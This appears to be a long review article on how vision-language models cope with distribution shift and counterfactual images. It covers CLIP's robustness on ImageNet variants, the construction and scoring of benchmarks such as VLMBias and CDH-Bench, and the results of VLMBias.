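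ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. It dropped by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-V2 was the exception, with a gain of 5.8 points, presumably because its images closely resemble ImageNet's. Even there, effective robustness fell from 5.7 points to 1.3, since the fitted classifier scored 75.9% and the line predicts 74.6% for a model with 85.4% standard accuracy.

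This experiment changes only the last step of the model, so it is good evidence that fitting to ImageNet removes much of CLIP's advantage, but it doesn't explain where the advantage came from. ImageNet is also only one reference point. On a newer version of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, Miller and colleagues found two CLIP models only slightly above the usual line. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied to the same images without further training did better relative to their standard accuracy.

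CLIP also differs from an ordinary classifier in its training images, its use of captions and its training objective. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) separates the effect of the captions from that of the images. It compares CLIP-style models trained on ImageNet-Captions, a collection of ImageNet pictures with accompanying text, with ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures with category labels. On most of the shifted sets, both groups showed the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted set, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Captions alone evidently weren't enough, and Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its training images.

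That conclusion rests partly on elimination. The ImageNet-Captions experiment holds the images fixed, so it provides more evidence about the limits of captions than about which property of web images matters. It also used much weaker models than CLIP. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) says the evidence comes from a "low accuracy regime" and considers the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. If captions help only when there are hundreds of millions of them, a small experiment would miss the effect. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues that captions do improve robustness. Still, a collection of 300 million images didn't help in tests by Taori and colleagues, which suggests that the number of images isn't the whole explanation either.

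Differences of 35 points or more are probably too large to explain by CLIP having seen the test images, or very similar ones, during training. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for copies of images from 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points, and the largest estimated gain was 0.6 points. ObjectNet can't have leaked, because its photographs appeared after the team had collected the training data. The search may have missed some copies, but leaked images would have to be far more common than this to produce such large differences.

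Near-copies are harder to rule out, since a web sketch of one goldfish could help a model recognize a test sketch of another. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing training images that were more similar to the test images than ImageNet's pictures are. CLIP models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy and were still much more robust than ImageNet classifiers with the same accuracy on standard ImageNet images. So close matches to the test images can't be the main reason for CLIP's robustness. But the remaining data may still have contained many sketches of other objects, from which a model could learn how sketches depict objects.

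Accuracy does seem to depend on some kind of coverage in the training data. OpenAI says that CLIP generalises poorly to images its training data doesn't cover, such as handwritten digits. CLIP classified 88% of these correctly, while people get 99.75%. Recognising digits is one of the easiest tasks in machine learning, and CLIP could read text in other images fairly well.

### Animals in unusual surroundings

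The ImageNet variants test CLIP on shortcuts that classifiers learned from ImageNet, but CLIP may rely on different ones. CounterAnimal, a dataset from 2024, is designed to test for CLIP's own shortcuts. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses the dataset, describes it as photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist. One part shows the animals in common surroundings and the other in uncommon ones, such as a polar bear on grass. The label is the same in both, so a model that recognises the bear by its body should do equally well on both parts.

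*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that for every CLIP model in the original comparison, accuracy was more than 5% lower on animals in uncommon surroundings than in common ones. CLIP's robustness on sketches and household objects evidently doesn't fully extend to these images. But the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much a model relies on the background, because the two groups contain different photographs, and an animal on an unusual background may also be further away or partly turned from the camera.

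The same paper checks this by masking out the background before classification. For two of the CLIP models, the gaps stayed at around 10% and 6%, which suggests that the grass was not the whole problem. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) blocked out different regions of the image to see which ones affected CLIP's answer, and attributes much of the drop to viewpoint, the size of the animal and confusion between similar species. Its replacement for CounterAnimal, COVAR, varies these factors systematically for each category.

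Backgrounds affect accuracy even when everything else stays the same. In the Waterbirds dataset, researchers pasted cut-out birds onto pictures of land or water, so the same birds can appear on both. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognised waterbirds as waterbirds 88.3% of the time on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. The pasted pictures look less natural than the photographs in CounterAnimal, and the pasting itself might confuse a model, but the birds are pasted onto both backgrounds.

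*From What to How* (2025) found over 220 cases in which internal components of CLIP models responded strongly to something other than the intended ImageNet category. The CLIP models were less easily misled by incidental features, such as backgrounds, than simple classifiers trained on ImageNet, but they did much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine, and with writing in the image. An ImageNet classifier doesn't process the text of its category names, so it can't make these mistakes in the same way. Training on captions seems to have made CLIP models more robust to incidental features while introducing some new weaknesses.

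### Corrupted images

Corruptions are the easiest shift to produce because software can apply them to any test set. ImageNet-C, the usual example, applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's test images. The labels remain correct and the tester controls the severity, so it is simple to measure how quickly accuracy declines as images get worse.

A model that handles added noise well may handle a new camera angle no better than other models do. Taori and colleagues compared accuracy under 38 corruptions with accuracy on natural shifts and found that accuracy under corruptions predicted accuracy on natural shifts weakly at most. A developer who wants a model for foggy roads would need real photographs of fog as well as simulated ones, because real fog also changes the traffic, the lighting and where people take pictures.

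How well standard accuracy predicts accuracy on corrupted images also depends on the corruption. In Miller and colleagues' experiments on small photographs, standard accuracy explained 99% of the variation in accuracy under simulated fog, but only 44% under one kind of random noise. The figure rose to 93% when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, so that neighbouring pixels varied together. Their simple Gaussian model predicts this, because in it the two accuracies follow a straight line only if the variation in the data keeps the same shape after the shift.

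For a model trained on web images, a blurred or heavily compressed photograph may not be out of distribution, because such photographs are common on the web. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a benchmark designed for these models and also reports tests of people in a psychophysics laboratory. Human tests are useful for any new distortion because they help show whether the images can still be recognized. If a model scores 40% on badly distorted images and people score 95%, the model is missing something that is still visible, but if people also score 40%, the distortion may have destroyed the information.

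### Shifted images and current models

Generative VLMs have mostly replaced ImageNet classifiers in public comparisons, but it is harder to measure how much accuracy they lose when only the images change. An ImageNet classifier has one task, so a tester can change the images and keep the task the same. Benchmarks for generative VLMs usually change the questions along with the images.

In tests by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 scored 14.5 points lower on microscopy questions than on MMMU-Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.2 points lower, perhaps because microscope images are rare in their training data. But the microscopy questions also require different knowledge, so these scores don't show how many points the models lost because the images were unfamiliar.

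The *AdaLoop* benchmark pairs an in-distribution and an OOD version of each task. Between the versions, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell 12.0 points from 92.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell 22.6 points from 71.3%. The lines that Taori and colleagues fitted are straight in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. Astra's odds fell from 12.5 to 4.2, a factor of 3.0, and Opus 5.5's fell from 2.5 to 0.95, a factor of 2.6, so Opus 5.5 lost slightly less by this measure. Astra's smaller drop in points is therefore not good evidence that it is more robust. Two models are too few to fit a line, so we can't tell from either comparison which one is more robust.

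*WorldBench* (2026) aims for visual variety rather than a particular shift. It covers a wide range of visual concepts, listed with the help of a language model, in seven domains that include living things, documents and scenes. It uses one image per concept from search engines and favors pictures that don't show the subject in its most typical form. Its 2,000 questions are ones that leading VLMs answered incorrectly but that people find natural.

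Selecting questions that models get wrong has the same effect here as in ImageNet-A. The models used for the selection are bound to score badly, and a later model may improve a lot just by making different mistakes. A low score on WorldBench shows that leading VLMs still fail on many ordinary-looking questions. It can't show how often they fail on varied images in general, because the benchmark excludes questions that the models answered correctly. Measuring that rate would require a random sample of questions about the same images.

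### When is an image out of distribution?

Anyone can easily check whether sketches are OOD for an ImageNet classifier by looking through the 1.28 million training images. When a VLM's developer keeps the training data private, outsiders have to guess which images are OOD. WorldBench's pictures came from search engines, so a model trained on web images may have seen some of them and has very likely seen many similar ones.

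Barbu and colleagues tried to make copies of ObjectNet images detectable in training sets by putting a one-pixel red border around each image. Testers remove the border before showing the image to a model. Only people with access to a training set can search it for bordered copies. Taking new photographs is more reliable. CLIP could not have trained on ObjectNet because the pictures were newer than CLIP's training data, but models trained years later could have. New photographs rule out copies, but they may still look just like millions of older ones.

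Effective robustness has the same problem. The line β made sense because Taori and colleagues fitted it to classifiers that had all trained on ImageNet, so a model above the line had gained something that ImageNet alone didn't provide. Current VLMs have no known training set in common, so a model above a line fitted to their scores on two benchmarks might simply have trained on more images like those in the harder benchmark. Miller and colleagues noted in 2021 that extra pretraining data changes what "in-distribution" means.

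Testers can avoid part of this problem by choosing images that contradict a known fact instead of images that are supposed to be unfamiliar. If a model is asked how many legs a three-legged bird in a picture has, "two" is wrong regardless of how many such pictures were in the training data.

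## How is a counterfactual test set built and scored?

Researchers build a counterfactual test set by pairing original images with counterfactual ones, then ask a model about the changed fact in both. Most of the work goes into ruling out other reasons for a wrong answer, such as a flawed image or a confusing question.

### Making a five-legged dog

The first step is to choose a fact that people would get right without looking. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, set out conditions for this when they built their benchmark, ViLP. Let Q be the question and I the altered image. The prior answer should be likely from the question alone and very unlikely once someone sees the image:

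P(prior answer | Q) ≥ δ₁ and P(prior answer | Q, I) ≤ δ₄.

The correct answer should behave the opposite way:

P(correct answer | Q) ≤ δ₄ and P(correct answer | Q, I) ≥ δ₂.

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are high probabilities and δ₄ is a low one. Luo and colleagues used these conditions as a guide and relied on what people would expect. For the question "How many legs does a dog have?", "four" is a good prior answer. The number of petals on a daisy would be a poor one, because few people know it.

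To make the animal images for VLMBias, Vo and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini list 100 well-known animals with clearly visible legs. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then drew each animal from the side, with its whole body in view, and edited the picture to add a leg. It made four separate attempts at each edit because some went wrong, for example by adding more than one leg. The researchers inspected the results and kept one good picture for each of 91 animals, including the domestic dog. They saved every picture at three sizes, which gave 273 test images but only 91 independent pictures.

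Image generators have priors too. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five circles in its logo, it often drew the usual four. Luo and colleagues sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to get one usable picture. For *CDH-Bench*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that repeated the unusual fact in several ways, for instance by asking for "exactly" a certain number of parts and then listing them from left to right. People still have to check the images, because if a four-legged dog were labeled as having five legs, a model that correctly counted four would be marked wrong for following its prior.

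The last step is to write the question. Vo and colleagues used two wordings, "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." Neither contains the word "dog" or a suggested number of legs. The right answer is "four" for the original image and "five" for the counterfactual one.

### What the controls rule out

A recognition check on the original images tests whether a model can identify the subject and interpret the question correctly. The five main models in VLMBias passed this check.

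The check can also fail, as it did in part of PriVE-Bench, the benchmark from *Seeing What Is Actually There*. Some of its counterfactual images are brain scans that combine a tumour from one type of MRI scan with surrounding tissue from another. Eight models averaged only 53.4% on the unaltered scans, so their errors on the altered scans are weak evidence about priors.

A model can pass the check on normal images by recalling the usual count, so it may still be poor at counting. For example, VLMBias includes Go boards with one line added or removed. A model could easily lose track of about 20 lines but still be right about a normal board if it knew that Go boards have 19. Small counts reduce this problem, so Alzahrani and colleagues kept most counts in CounterCount small. Even so, accuracy on their counterfactual images fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven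 or more.

Matching the pictures in each pair helps rule out other explanations for an error. If the ordinary dog stood on a lawn and the five-legged one in a dark room, the model might miscount the legs because of the lighting. Chen and colleagues kept the viewpoint, background and style as similar as possible within each pair. They argue that when a model is right on the original and wrong on the counterfactual, the best explanation is that the model's prior overrode the image. Matching alone doesn't establish this, because the added leg may be harder to see than the other four, for example if it is partly hidden behind one of them.

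Using the same image generator for the original and the counterfactual prevents a mismatch in how they look. If the originals were photographs and the counterfactuals were generated, models might do worse on the counterfactuals because they look artificial. Vo et al. and Alzahrani et al. avoided this by generating and editing each animal picture with the same model. In PriVE-Bench, 277 of the 472 non-medical originals came from the web and 195 from image generators. The web pictures may also have been in the tested models' training data. Even with a single generator, only the counterfactual has been edited. A stricter control would edit the original too, for example by changing the colour of a dog's collar.

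A model's failures could also come from a quirk of images generated by its own developer's tools. Vo and colleagues checked for this with the logos they made using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The three OpenAI models gave the prior answer for 89 to 91% of the altered logos, compared with 97 to 98% for the models from Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's models may have had a small advantage on these images, but models from all three companies failed on most of them.

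Human baselines test whether people can see the right answer in the image. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people ten animal pictures each, half of them altered. People who saw each picture for 0.2 seconds were right on 50% of the altered ones, and people who saw each for two seconds were right on 93.75%.

The 97.5% human accuracy on CounterCount's altered images isn't fully comparable with a single model's score, because Alzahrani and colleagues showed each image to 25 people and took the majority answer. If each person were right only 70% of the time and they made mistakes independently, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. The result is good evidence that the pictures are clear, but it doesn't measure how often one person answers correctly.

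Asking the same question in different words tests whether a model's errors come from the phrasing. "How many legs does this animal have?" could be read as a question about the species, whereas "Count the legs" is harder to misread. The wording made little difference in VLMBias, where the five main models averaged 16.45% with the first type and 17.65% with the second.

### Correct answers, prior answers and other errors

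Each response to a counterfactual image falls into one of three groups. For the five-legged dog, "five" is correct, "four" is the prior answer, and anything else is another error. The bias rate is the share of all responses that give the prior answer. Accuracy alone can hide large differences in this rate, as it does for two models in VLMBias. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Model | Correct | Prior answer (bias rate) | Other error |
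|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.6% | 52.6% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.6% | 76.6% | 6.8% |

Sonnet and Qwen are wrong equally often, but almost all of Sonnet's errors are prior answers, while more than a third of Qwen's are not. A developer who looked only at accuracy might try the same fix for both.

Chen and colleagues' "commonsense collapse rate" is the share of errors, rather than of all responses, that match the prior answer. Multiplying it by the share of responses that are wrong gives the bias rate. The two measures can rank models differently. On CDH-Bench's multiple-choice questions, Kimi K2.5 had a higher collapse rate than GPT-5.4-mini (85.9% versus 78.6%) but a lower bias rate (30.3% versus 36.7%), because it made fewer errors.

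Researchers also have to sort each free-text answer into one of the three groups. Vo and colleagues ask for a number in curly brackets, which a program can read. Luo and colleagues ask for a single word and check it against a list of synonyms and plurals. PriVE-Bench uses a language model to sort yes/no and open-ended answers, giving it the question, the response and a description of each group, but not the picture. One language model judged the closed-source VLMs and another judged the open-source ones, so small differences between the two sets may come from the judge.

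A high bias rate doesn't prove that the prior caused the errors, because a model that counts a five-legged dog's legs but misses one also answers "four". A larger change makes this overlap less likely. If the dog had six legs, a model that missed one would answer "five", which is wrong but doesn't match the prior. CounterCount includes changes of this size, such as a cat with two extra tails.

A model can also give the prior answer by guessing. With four options, random guessing picks the prior answer a quarter of the time, and a third of the errors match the prior. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the bias rate is 100% minus accuracy and adds no information.

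One way to test the explanation is to remove the prior and keep the counting task. If a model shown five plain bars answers "four" about as often as it does for the five-legged dog, poor counting is probably enough to explain the error. If it counts the bars correctly, the prior is a better explanation, although legs may still be harder to separate than bars.

A falling bias rate can also be misleading. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini two labelled examples, one of an animal with four legs and one with five, and a hint that the animal in the next picture had an unusual number of legs. The model's bias rate on the animals fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. The hint ruled out the usual answer, but most of the model's new answers were also wrong.

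### Pair scoring

Pair scoring credits a model only if it answers correctly for both the original image and its counterfactual. A model that says every dog has five legs gets 100% on the five-legged dogs, but its pair score is zero because it is wrong about all the ordinary ones. Pair scoring also reduces the expected score from random guessing, from 50% to 25% on yes/no questions and from 25% to 6.25% on questions with four options.

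The two separate accuracies limit what the pair score can be. If a model's accuracy is a on the originals and c on the counterfactuals, its pair score is at least a + c − 1 and at most the smaller of a and c. For the 16 models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, the average accuracies of 91.6% and 49.5% put the average pair score between 41.1% and 49.5%. Calculating the exact average requires each model's answers to each pair.

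Pair scoring is useful when a model leans towards one answer. In CDH-Bench's yes/no test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 90.3% on the counterfactual images and 87.7% on the originals. The higher counterfactual score may partly reflect a lean towards "no", which is the right answer for the counterfactual and the wrong one for the original. Chen and colleagues suggest that a cautious model may answer "no" more often when a question contains conflicting claims. Under pair scoring, a model gets no credit for answering "no" to both images. Given its two separate scores, Gemini's pair score must lie between 78.0% and 87.7%.

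The originals also matter when someone tries to fix a model. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) points out that weakening the prior may correct errors on counterfactual images while causing new ones on ordinary images, where the prior was helping. A pair score rises only if the model gets both images right in more pairs, but it doesn't show which image the model got wrong. It is therefore best reported alongside the separate accuracies on original and counterfactual images.

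### How the benchmarks differ

The table compares seven benchmarks. The image counts for HallusionBench, PhD and VLind-Bench come from Vo and colleagues and include only counterfactual images. Vo and colleagues also class the prompts of these three as biased, but they were contrasting the benchmarks with their own, so they may have emphasised the weaknesses. Their comparison table leaves out WHOOPS!, and a dash marks the missing details.

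| Benchmark | What is changed | Question type | Number of images | Does the prompt state the falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHOOPS! | Scenes made to defy common sense | Visual commonsense reasoning | – | – |
| HallusionBench | Various facts, in images chosen by hand | Yes/no | 181 | Yes |
| PhD | Commonsense facts, such as whether a mouse is smaller than a cat | Yes/no | 750 | Yes |
| VLind-Bench | Commonsense facts about familiar subjects | Yes/no | 2,576 | Yes |
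| ViLP | Shape, texture, parts and unusual combinations | One-word answer | 900, in sets of three | One version puts a fact that favours the prior answer before the question |
| CDH-Bench | Counts, attributes and relations | Yes/no and multiple choice | 600, in 300 pairs | The yes/no question contains both the usual and the altered fact |
| PriVE-Bench | Object parts, counts, logos, everyday objects and MRI scans | Yes/no, multiple choice and open-ended | 722 originals and 1,469 counterfactuals | Yes, the main runs state what is usually true |

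ViLP pairs each question with three images, and the prior answer is right for only one of them. The questions are meant to be answerable from text alone. For example, "What's the tall animal with the longest neck shown?" suggests a giraffe, but the image may show an elephant with a long neck. A model can get the prior answer from such a question without seeing the image, but it can't reliably do so with the neutral question about the dog's legs, so errors on ViLP may come from the question's text alone.

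Some changes are also more open to dispute. One ViLP question asks which animal stores fat in its humps and shows a horse with humps. Vo and colleagues object that such an animal may no longer count as a horse. Counting questions are less open to this objection, because a dog with an extra leg is still a dog, and people can agree on the number of legs even if they disagree about what to call the animal. Only 12 of ViLP's 300 questions involve counting.

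Accuracy drops on yes/no and multiple-choice questions are not directly comparable. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on yes/no questions and 25% on multiple-choice questions, so accuracy has less room to fall on yes/no questions. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell from originals to counterfactuals by an average of 16.4 points on yes/no questions and 25.2 points on multiple-choice questions. They conclude that models are more likely to choose the prior answer when they see it among the options. But the drops are almost the same, 32.8% and 33.6%, when divided by the range between guessing and a perfect score. This correction assumes that models guess when they don't use the picture, which may not be true, but it makes the difference between formats much less convincing.

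### Why leading questions cause trouble

Suppose a picture shows a cat that is smaller than a mouse, and the question is "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" A model might wrongly answer "yes" because it recognised the animals and recalled their usual sizes, because it used only the question, or because it tends to agree with whatever a question suggests. The tester can't tell from this answer whether the picture or the prompt triggered it.

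Besides two counting questions, Vo and colleagues include a question in VLMBias that has the same weakness: "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" If a model answers "yes" for a five-legged dog, it could be relying on its prior that dogs have four legs or simply tending to agree. Alzahrani and colleagues left yes/no questions out of CounterCount because VLMs tend to answer "yes".

A second question can separate a bias toward "yes" from reliance on the prior that dogs have four legs. Suppose a model counts correctly on a share v of the five-legged dogs, says "yes" regardless on a share y, and answers from the prior on the remaining share r. Its accuracy is v on "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" and v + y on "Is this an animal with 5 legs?" If these accuracies are 25% and 60%, then y is 35% and r is 40%. A tester who asked only the first question might attribute the entire 75% error rate to the prior.

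Chen and colleagues put both the original and the counterfactual detail in each yes/no question, as in "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?" They ask the identical question about both pictures and argue that this removes any effect of the wording. But a model that always says "yes" would still be right on every original and wrong on every counterfactual, the same result as a model that always follows its prior. If half the pairs reversed the claim to "6 wings and not 2 wings", the model that always says "yes" would be right on half of the originals and half of the counterfactuals.

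Some of the multiple-choice questions, such as "What is unusual about the hands in this image?", suggest that something is wrong with the hands even when they are normal. This hint may help a model notice a sixth finger, so a good score wouldn't show that the model would have noticed it unprompted.

Naming the subject in the prompt can affect accuracy. When Vo and colleagues replaced neutral descriptions such as "this puzzle" with "this Sudoku puzzle", o4-mini's accuracy fell from 20.3% to 13.2% and Sonnet 3.7's from 16.6% to 14.2%. Alzahrani and colleagues did the opposite, replacing names such as "parrot" with "animal", and found almost no change. The two results may be compatible. Most of o4-mini's loss came from counting chess pieces, where its accuracy fell from 44.1% to 15.6%. On animals, its accuracy was 0.2% with either wording. A score that low can hardly fall further, so the animal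 pictures in VLMBias can't show whether naming the animal lowers accuracy.

PriVE-Bench also tells the model what is usually true before asking about the picture. *Seeing What Is Actually There* calls this a stress test, and it is a reasonable way to check whether a model will answer from the picture rather than the reminder. But the resulting bias rate combines the effects of the picture and the reminder. Separating them would require asking about the same pictures again without the reminder.

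## What did VLMBias find?

On the counterfactual images in VLMBias, five leading models of early 2025 averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their responses were the answer expected from prior knowledge. Some of the worst results came from familiar subjects with small counts, such as animals with one extra leg, for which average accuracy was 2.12%.

Vo and colleagues released the paper in 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Newer models have since superseded all five.

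### Results in seven domains

VLMBias covers seven domains. Each image comes with two counting questions and one yes/no question, except for the illusions, which come with three yes/no questions. The table shows averages over the five models for the first two questions. Its last column is 100% minus the sum of the two columns before it.

| Domain | What changes | Images | Correct | Prior answer | Other error |
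|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 273 | 2.12% | 94.14% | 3.74% |
| Logos | Extra stripes, curves, circles, points or prongs | 207 | 6.13% | 92.99% | 0.88% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 120 | 9.25% | 88.92% | 1.83% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 144 | 26.25% | 67.92% | 5.83% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 84 | 2.26% | 93.45% | 4.29% |
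| Optical illusions | Lines or circles that no longer match (in half of the images) | 396 | 50.87% | 49.05% | 0.08% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.44% | 43.45% | 34.11% |
| Mean of the domains | | 1,392 | 17.05% | 75.70% | 7.25% |

Vo and colleagues describe all 1,392 images as counterfactual, but 198 of them are unaltered illusions. The total also counts each picture three times, once for each size, so there are 464 distinct pictures, of which 398 are altered. Some results therefore rest on very few pictures. For example, no model answered any counting question about Go boards correctly, but the benchmark has only four distinct Go boards.

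All five models scored 100% on the recognition check, which used 66 unaltered pictures. The check left out the patterned grids, which the researchers had invented. For the illusions, it tested whether the models knew each illusion's name and textbook answer, not whether they could compare the lines or circles in a picture.

GPT-4.1 gave about nine tenths of all the models' correct answers on animals. It was right on 9.52% of the questions, while Gemini and Sonnet were right on none. But on another 10.81%, GPT-4.1 gave a number that was neither the correct one nor the usual one, such as "six" for a five-legged elephant. So when it didn't give the usual number of legs, it was wrong slightly more often than right.

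The models' mistakes were also consistent. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 five times on the whole benchmark, and the most common answer to each question made up 92.79% of the responses on average. Random counting errors would have produced more varied answers. The models answered only 26.55% of the questions correctly in at least one of the five attempts. Sonnet's stated confidence averaged 97.77%, although its accuracy was about 16%.

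### Why the illusions look better

The 50.87% for optical illusions is close to the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions. The images are based on six classic illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles look unequal because of the sizes of the circles around them. Half of the images show the classic version, where the answer to "Are the two red circles equal in size?" is "yes". In the other half, the researchers made the circles unequal, so the answer is "no".

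Average accuracy was 78.02% on the classic versions and 23.74% on the altered ones. GPT-4.1 had the largest drop, from 92.17% to 5.05%. Sonnet 3.7 scored higher on the altered versions (65.91%) than on the classic ones (42.68%). A combined score for both versions hides these differences.

The models' low accuracy on altered illusions could come from recalling textbook answers or from a tendency to answer "yes" to any question. The textbook answer is "yes" for all six illusions, meaning that the lines or circles match, so either cause would produce the same results.

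The 49.05% bias rate for illusions is the same as the error rate, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer and the benchmark counts it as the biased one. On the altered versions, the biased answer is the textbook answer, "yes". On the classic versions, it is "no", because a person fooled by the illusion would say that.

The six domains other than illusions average 11.4% correct answers and 80.1% prior answers. Including only the altered half of the illusions gives a mean accuracy of 13.2% over all seven domains. The published 17.05% therefore slightly overstates the models' accuracy on altered images.

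### Expectations that come from the image

The patterned grids test whether a model can be misled by a pattern it could not have learned in training. Each grid has between 6×6 and 12×12 cells, filled with dots or tally marks. The number of marks rises from one at the edges towards the centre. One cell breaks the pattern, and the model must say how many marks that cell contains. For example, cell C3 might have two dots instead of the expected three.

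The models answered correctly 22.44% of the time and gave the number that fits the pattern 43.45% of the time. Vo and colleagues conclude that the surrounding cells influenced how the models read the odd cell. This error would differ in kind from saying that a dog has four legs, because the expectation comes from the image rather than from prior knowledge.

However, some of these errors have simpler explanations. C4 and D3, which are next to C3, each contain three marks. A model that counted the marks in one of those cells by mistake would give the pattern's number without inferring any pattern. In some of the dot grids, the researchers replaced one dot with a triangle, square or star and asked for the number of circles. A model that counted every shape would also give the pattern's number.

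The models also gave answers that were neither correct nor expected 34.11% of the time, compared with 5.83% or less in every other domain. This suggests that they had trouble finding or reading the cells. A test on cells that follow the pattern could have measured this difficulty, but it would need a way to tell whether a model read a cell or guessed it correctly from the pattern.

### Changing the question or the picture

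Vo and colleagues ran three further tests to find out what triggers the prior answer. They asked the yes/no question about the same images, wrote the subject's name into each image, and removed the background. The last two tests used the original counting questions, or the comparison questions for illusions.

| Model | Original test | Yes/no question | Name written in the image | Background removed |
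|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02% | 20.63% | 12.04% | 40.73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.59% | 23.08% | 13.78% | 42.54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.88% | 26.10% | 11.21% | 39.65% |
| o3 | 18.50% | 26.15% | 12.09% | 35.25% |
| o4-mini | 20.25% | 29.61% | 13.69% | 32.54% |
| Mean | 17.05% | 25.11% | 12.56% | 38.14% |

On the yes/no question, the models scored 100% on original images and an average of 25.11% on counterfactual ones. This is consistent with the counting test results, but the correct answer was "no" for every counterfactual image, so a general tendency to answer "yes" may explain part of the drop.

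Some of the yes/no questions also have debatable answers. "Is this a 9x9 Sudoku puzzle?" has a clear answer when the puzzle has ten rows. The answer to "Are the logos on these shoes Adidas logos?" is less obviously "no" when the design has a fourth stripe, because a person might reasonably call it an Adidas logo with a mistake in it. Flags raise the same problem, since a flag with one extra stripe might still count as the flag of its country.

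In another yes/no test, the researchers showed each model the original and altered animals together and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" for only 11.76% of the pairs. Seeing a normal animal for comparison evidently wasn't enough to make them notice the extra leg. But a tendency to answer "yes" could have lowered this score too, because the correct answer was always "no".

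#### Writing the subject's name into the image

For the second test, Vo and colleagues added a strip with the subject's name, such as "Adidas" or "Ebbinghaus illusion", at the top of each image and left the rest unchanged. Mean accuracy fell by 4.49 points, from 17.05% to 12.56%. The drop was largest for o4-mini and o3, at 6.56 and 6.41 points, and smallest for GPT-4.1, at 2.67 points.

The researchers take this as evidence that knowledge learned from text influences the count. The name gives the model no new information about the number of stripes in the image, but it makes the subject, and therefore its usual number of stripes, easier to identify. A strip with an unrelated word would be a useful control. If that also lowered accuracy by four or five points, the extra text might just be distracting the model.

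#### Removing the background

Removing the background more than doubled mean accuracy, from 17.05% to 38.14%, and reduced the bias rate from 75.70% to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the models to give the usual answer.

"Background" has a broad meaning in this experiment. For logos, the researchers used software to cut the logo out of the photograph. For animals, they also cropped the picture, apparently to the lower half with the legs, which removes much of the animal as well as the scenery. For flags and other drawn images, they used code to remove or greatly change the surroundings. The result therefore shows the effect of removing many clues to the subject's identity, not just the scenery.

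After cropping, the models gave the usual number less often, but they replaced it with a different wrong number about as often as with the correct one. Answers matching the prior fell by 40.58 points, while correct answers rose by 21.09 points and other errors rose by 19.49 points, from 7.25% to 26.74%. Cropping could also help by making small details easier to see, but that alone should have made nearly all the answers that stopped matching the prior correct.

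Removing the background also reversed the order of the models. The most accurate models in the original test, o4-mini and o3, became the least accurate. Sonnet 3.7's accuracy rose by 25.95 points and o4-mini's by only 12.29, even though o4-mini's bias rate fell more. So a model that does relatively well when strong clues to the usual answer are present is not necessarily the best at counting without them.

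### How well do people do?

Vo and colleagues tested people only on the animal pictures. Each person saw every picture for the same length of time but could take as long as they liked to answer. The last two columns below refer to the counterfactual pictures.

| Viewing time | People | Correct on originals | Correct on counterfactuals | Prior answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 18 | 93.33% | 50.00% | 34.44% |
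| 0.5 seconds | 16 | 98.75% | 70.00% | 17.50% |
| 1 second | 28 | 97.86% | 82.86% | 14.29% |
| 2 seconds | 16 | 100.00% | 93.75% | 5.00% |

People make the same kind of mistake when they have almost no time to look. More than two thirds of their errors at a 0.2-second viewing time were the answers expected from prior knowledge. The models had no comparable time limit but averaged 2.12% accuracy on these animals.

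The comparison slightly favours people. They chose from a list of options, while the models had to write a number. Half of the pictures each person saw were also altered, so after seeing a five-legged dog, a participant would have had good reason to count carefully in later pictures. The models had no such warning because they answered about each image separately. These differences probably explain little of the gap, which is more than 90 points.

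In their conclusion, Vo and colleagues say that people working under time limits score from about 45% to about 96% on the benchmark. The appendix does not break this range down by domain. The upper end is close to the 96.88% that people scored at two seconds on original and counterfactual animals combined. The lower end is below the lowest published accuracy for animals, which was 50.00%. There are no published human scores for the other six domains, so it is unclear how well people would do on a small car logo or a Go board with 20 lines.

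### Could the models count in the first place?

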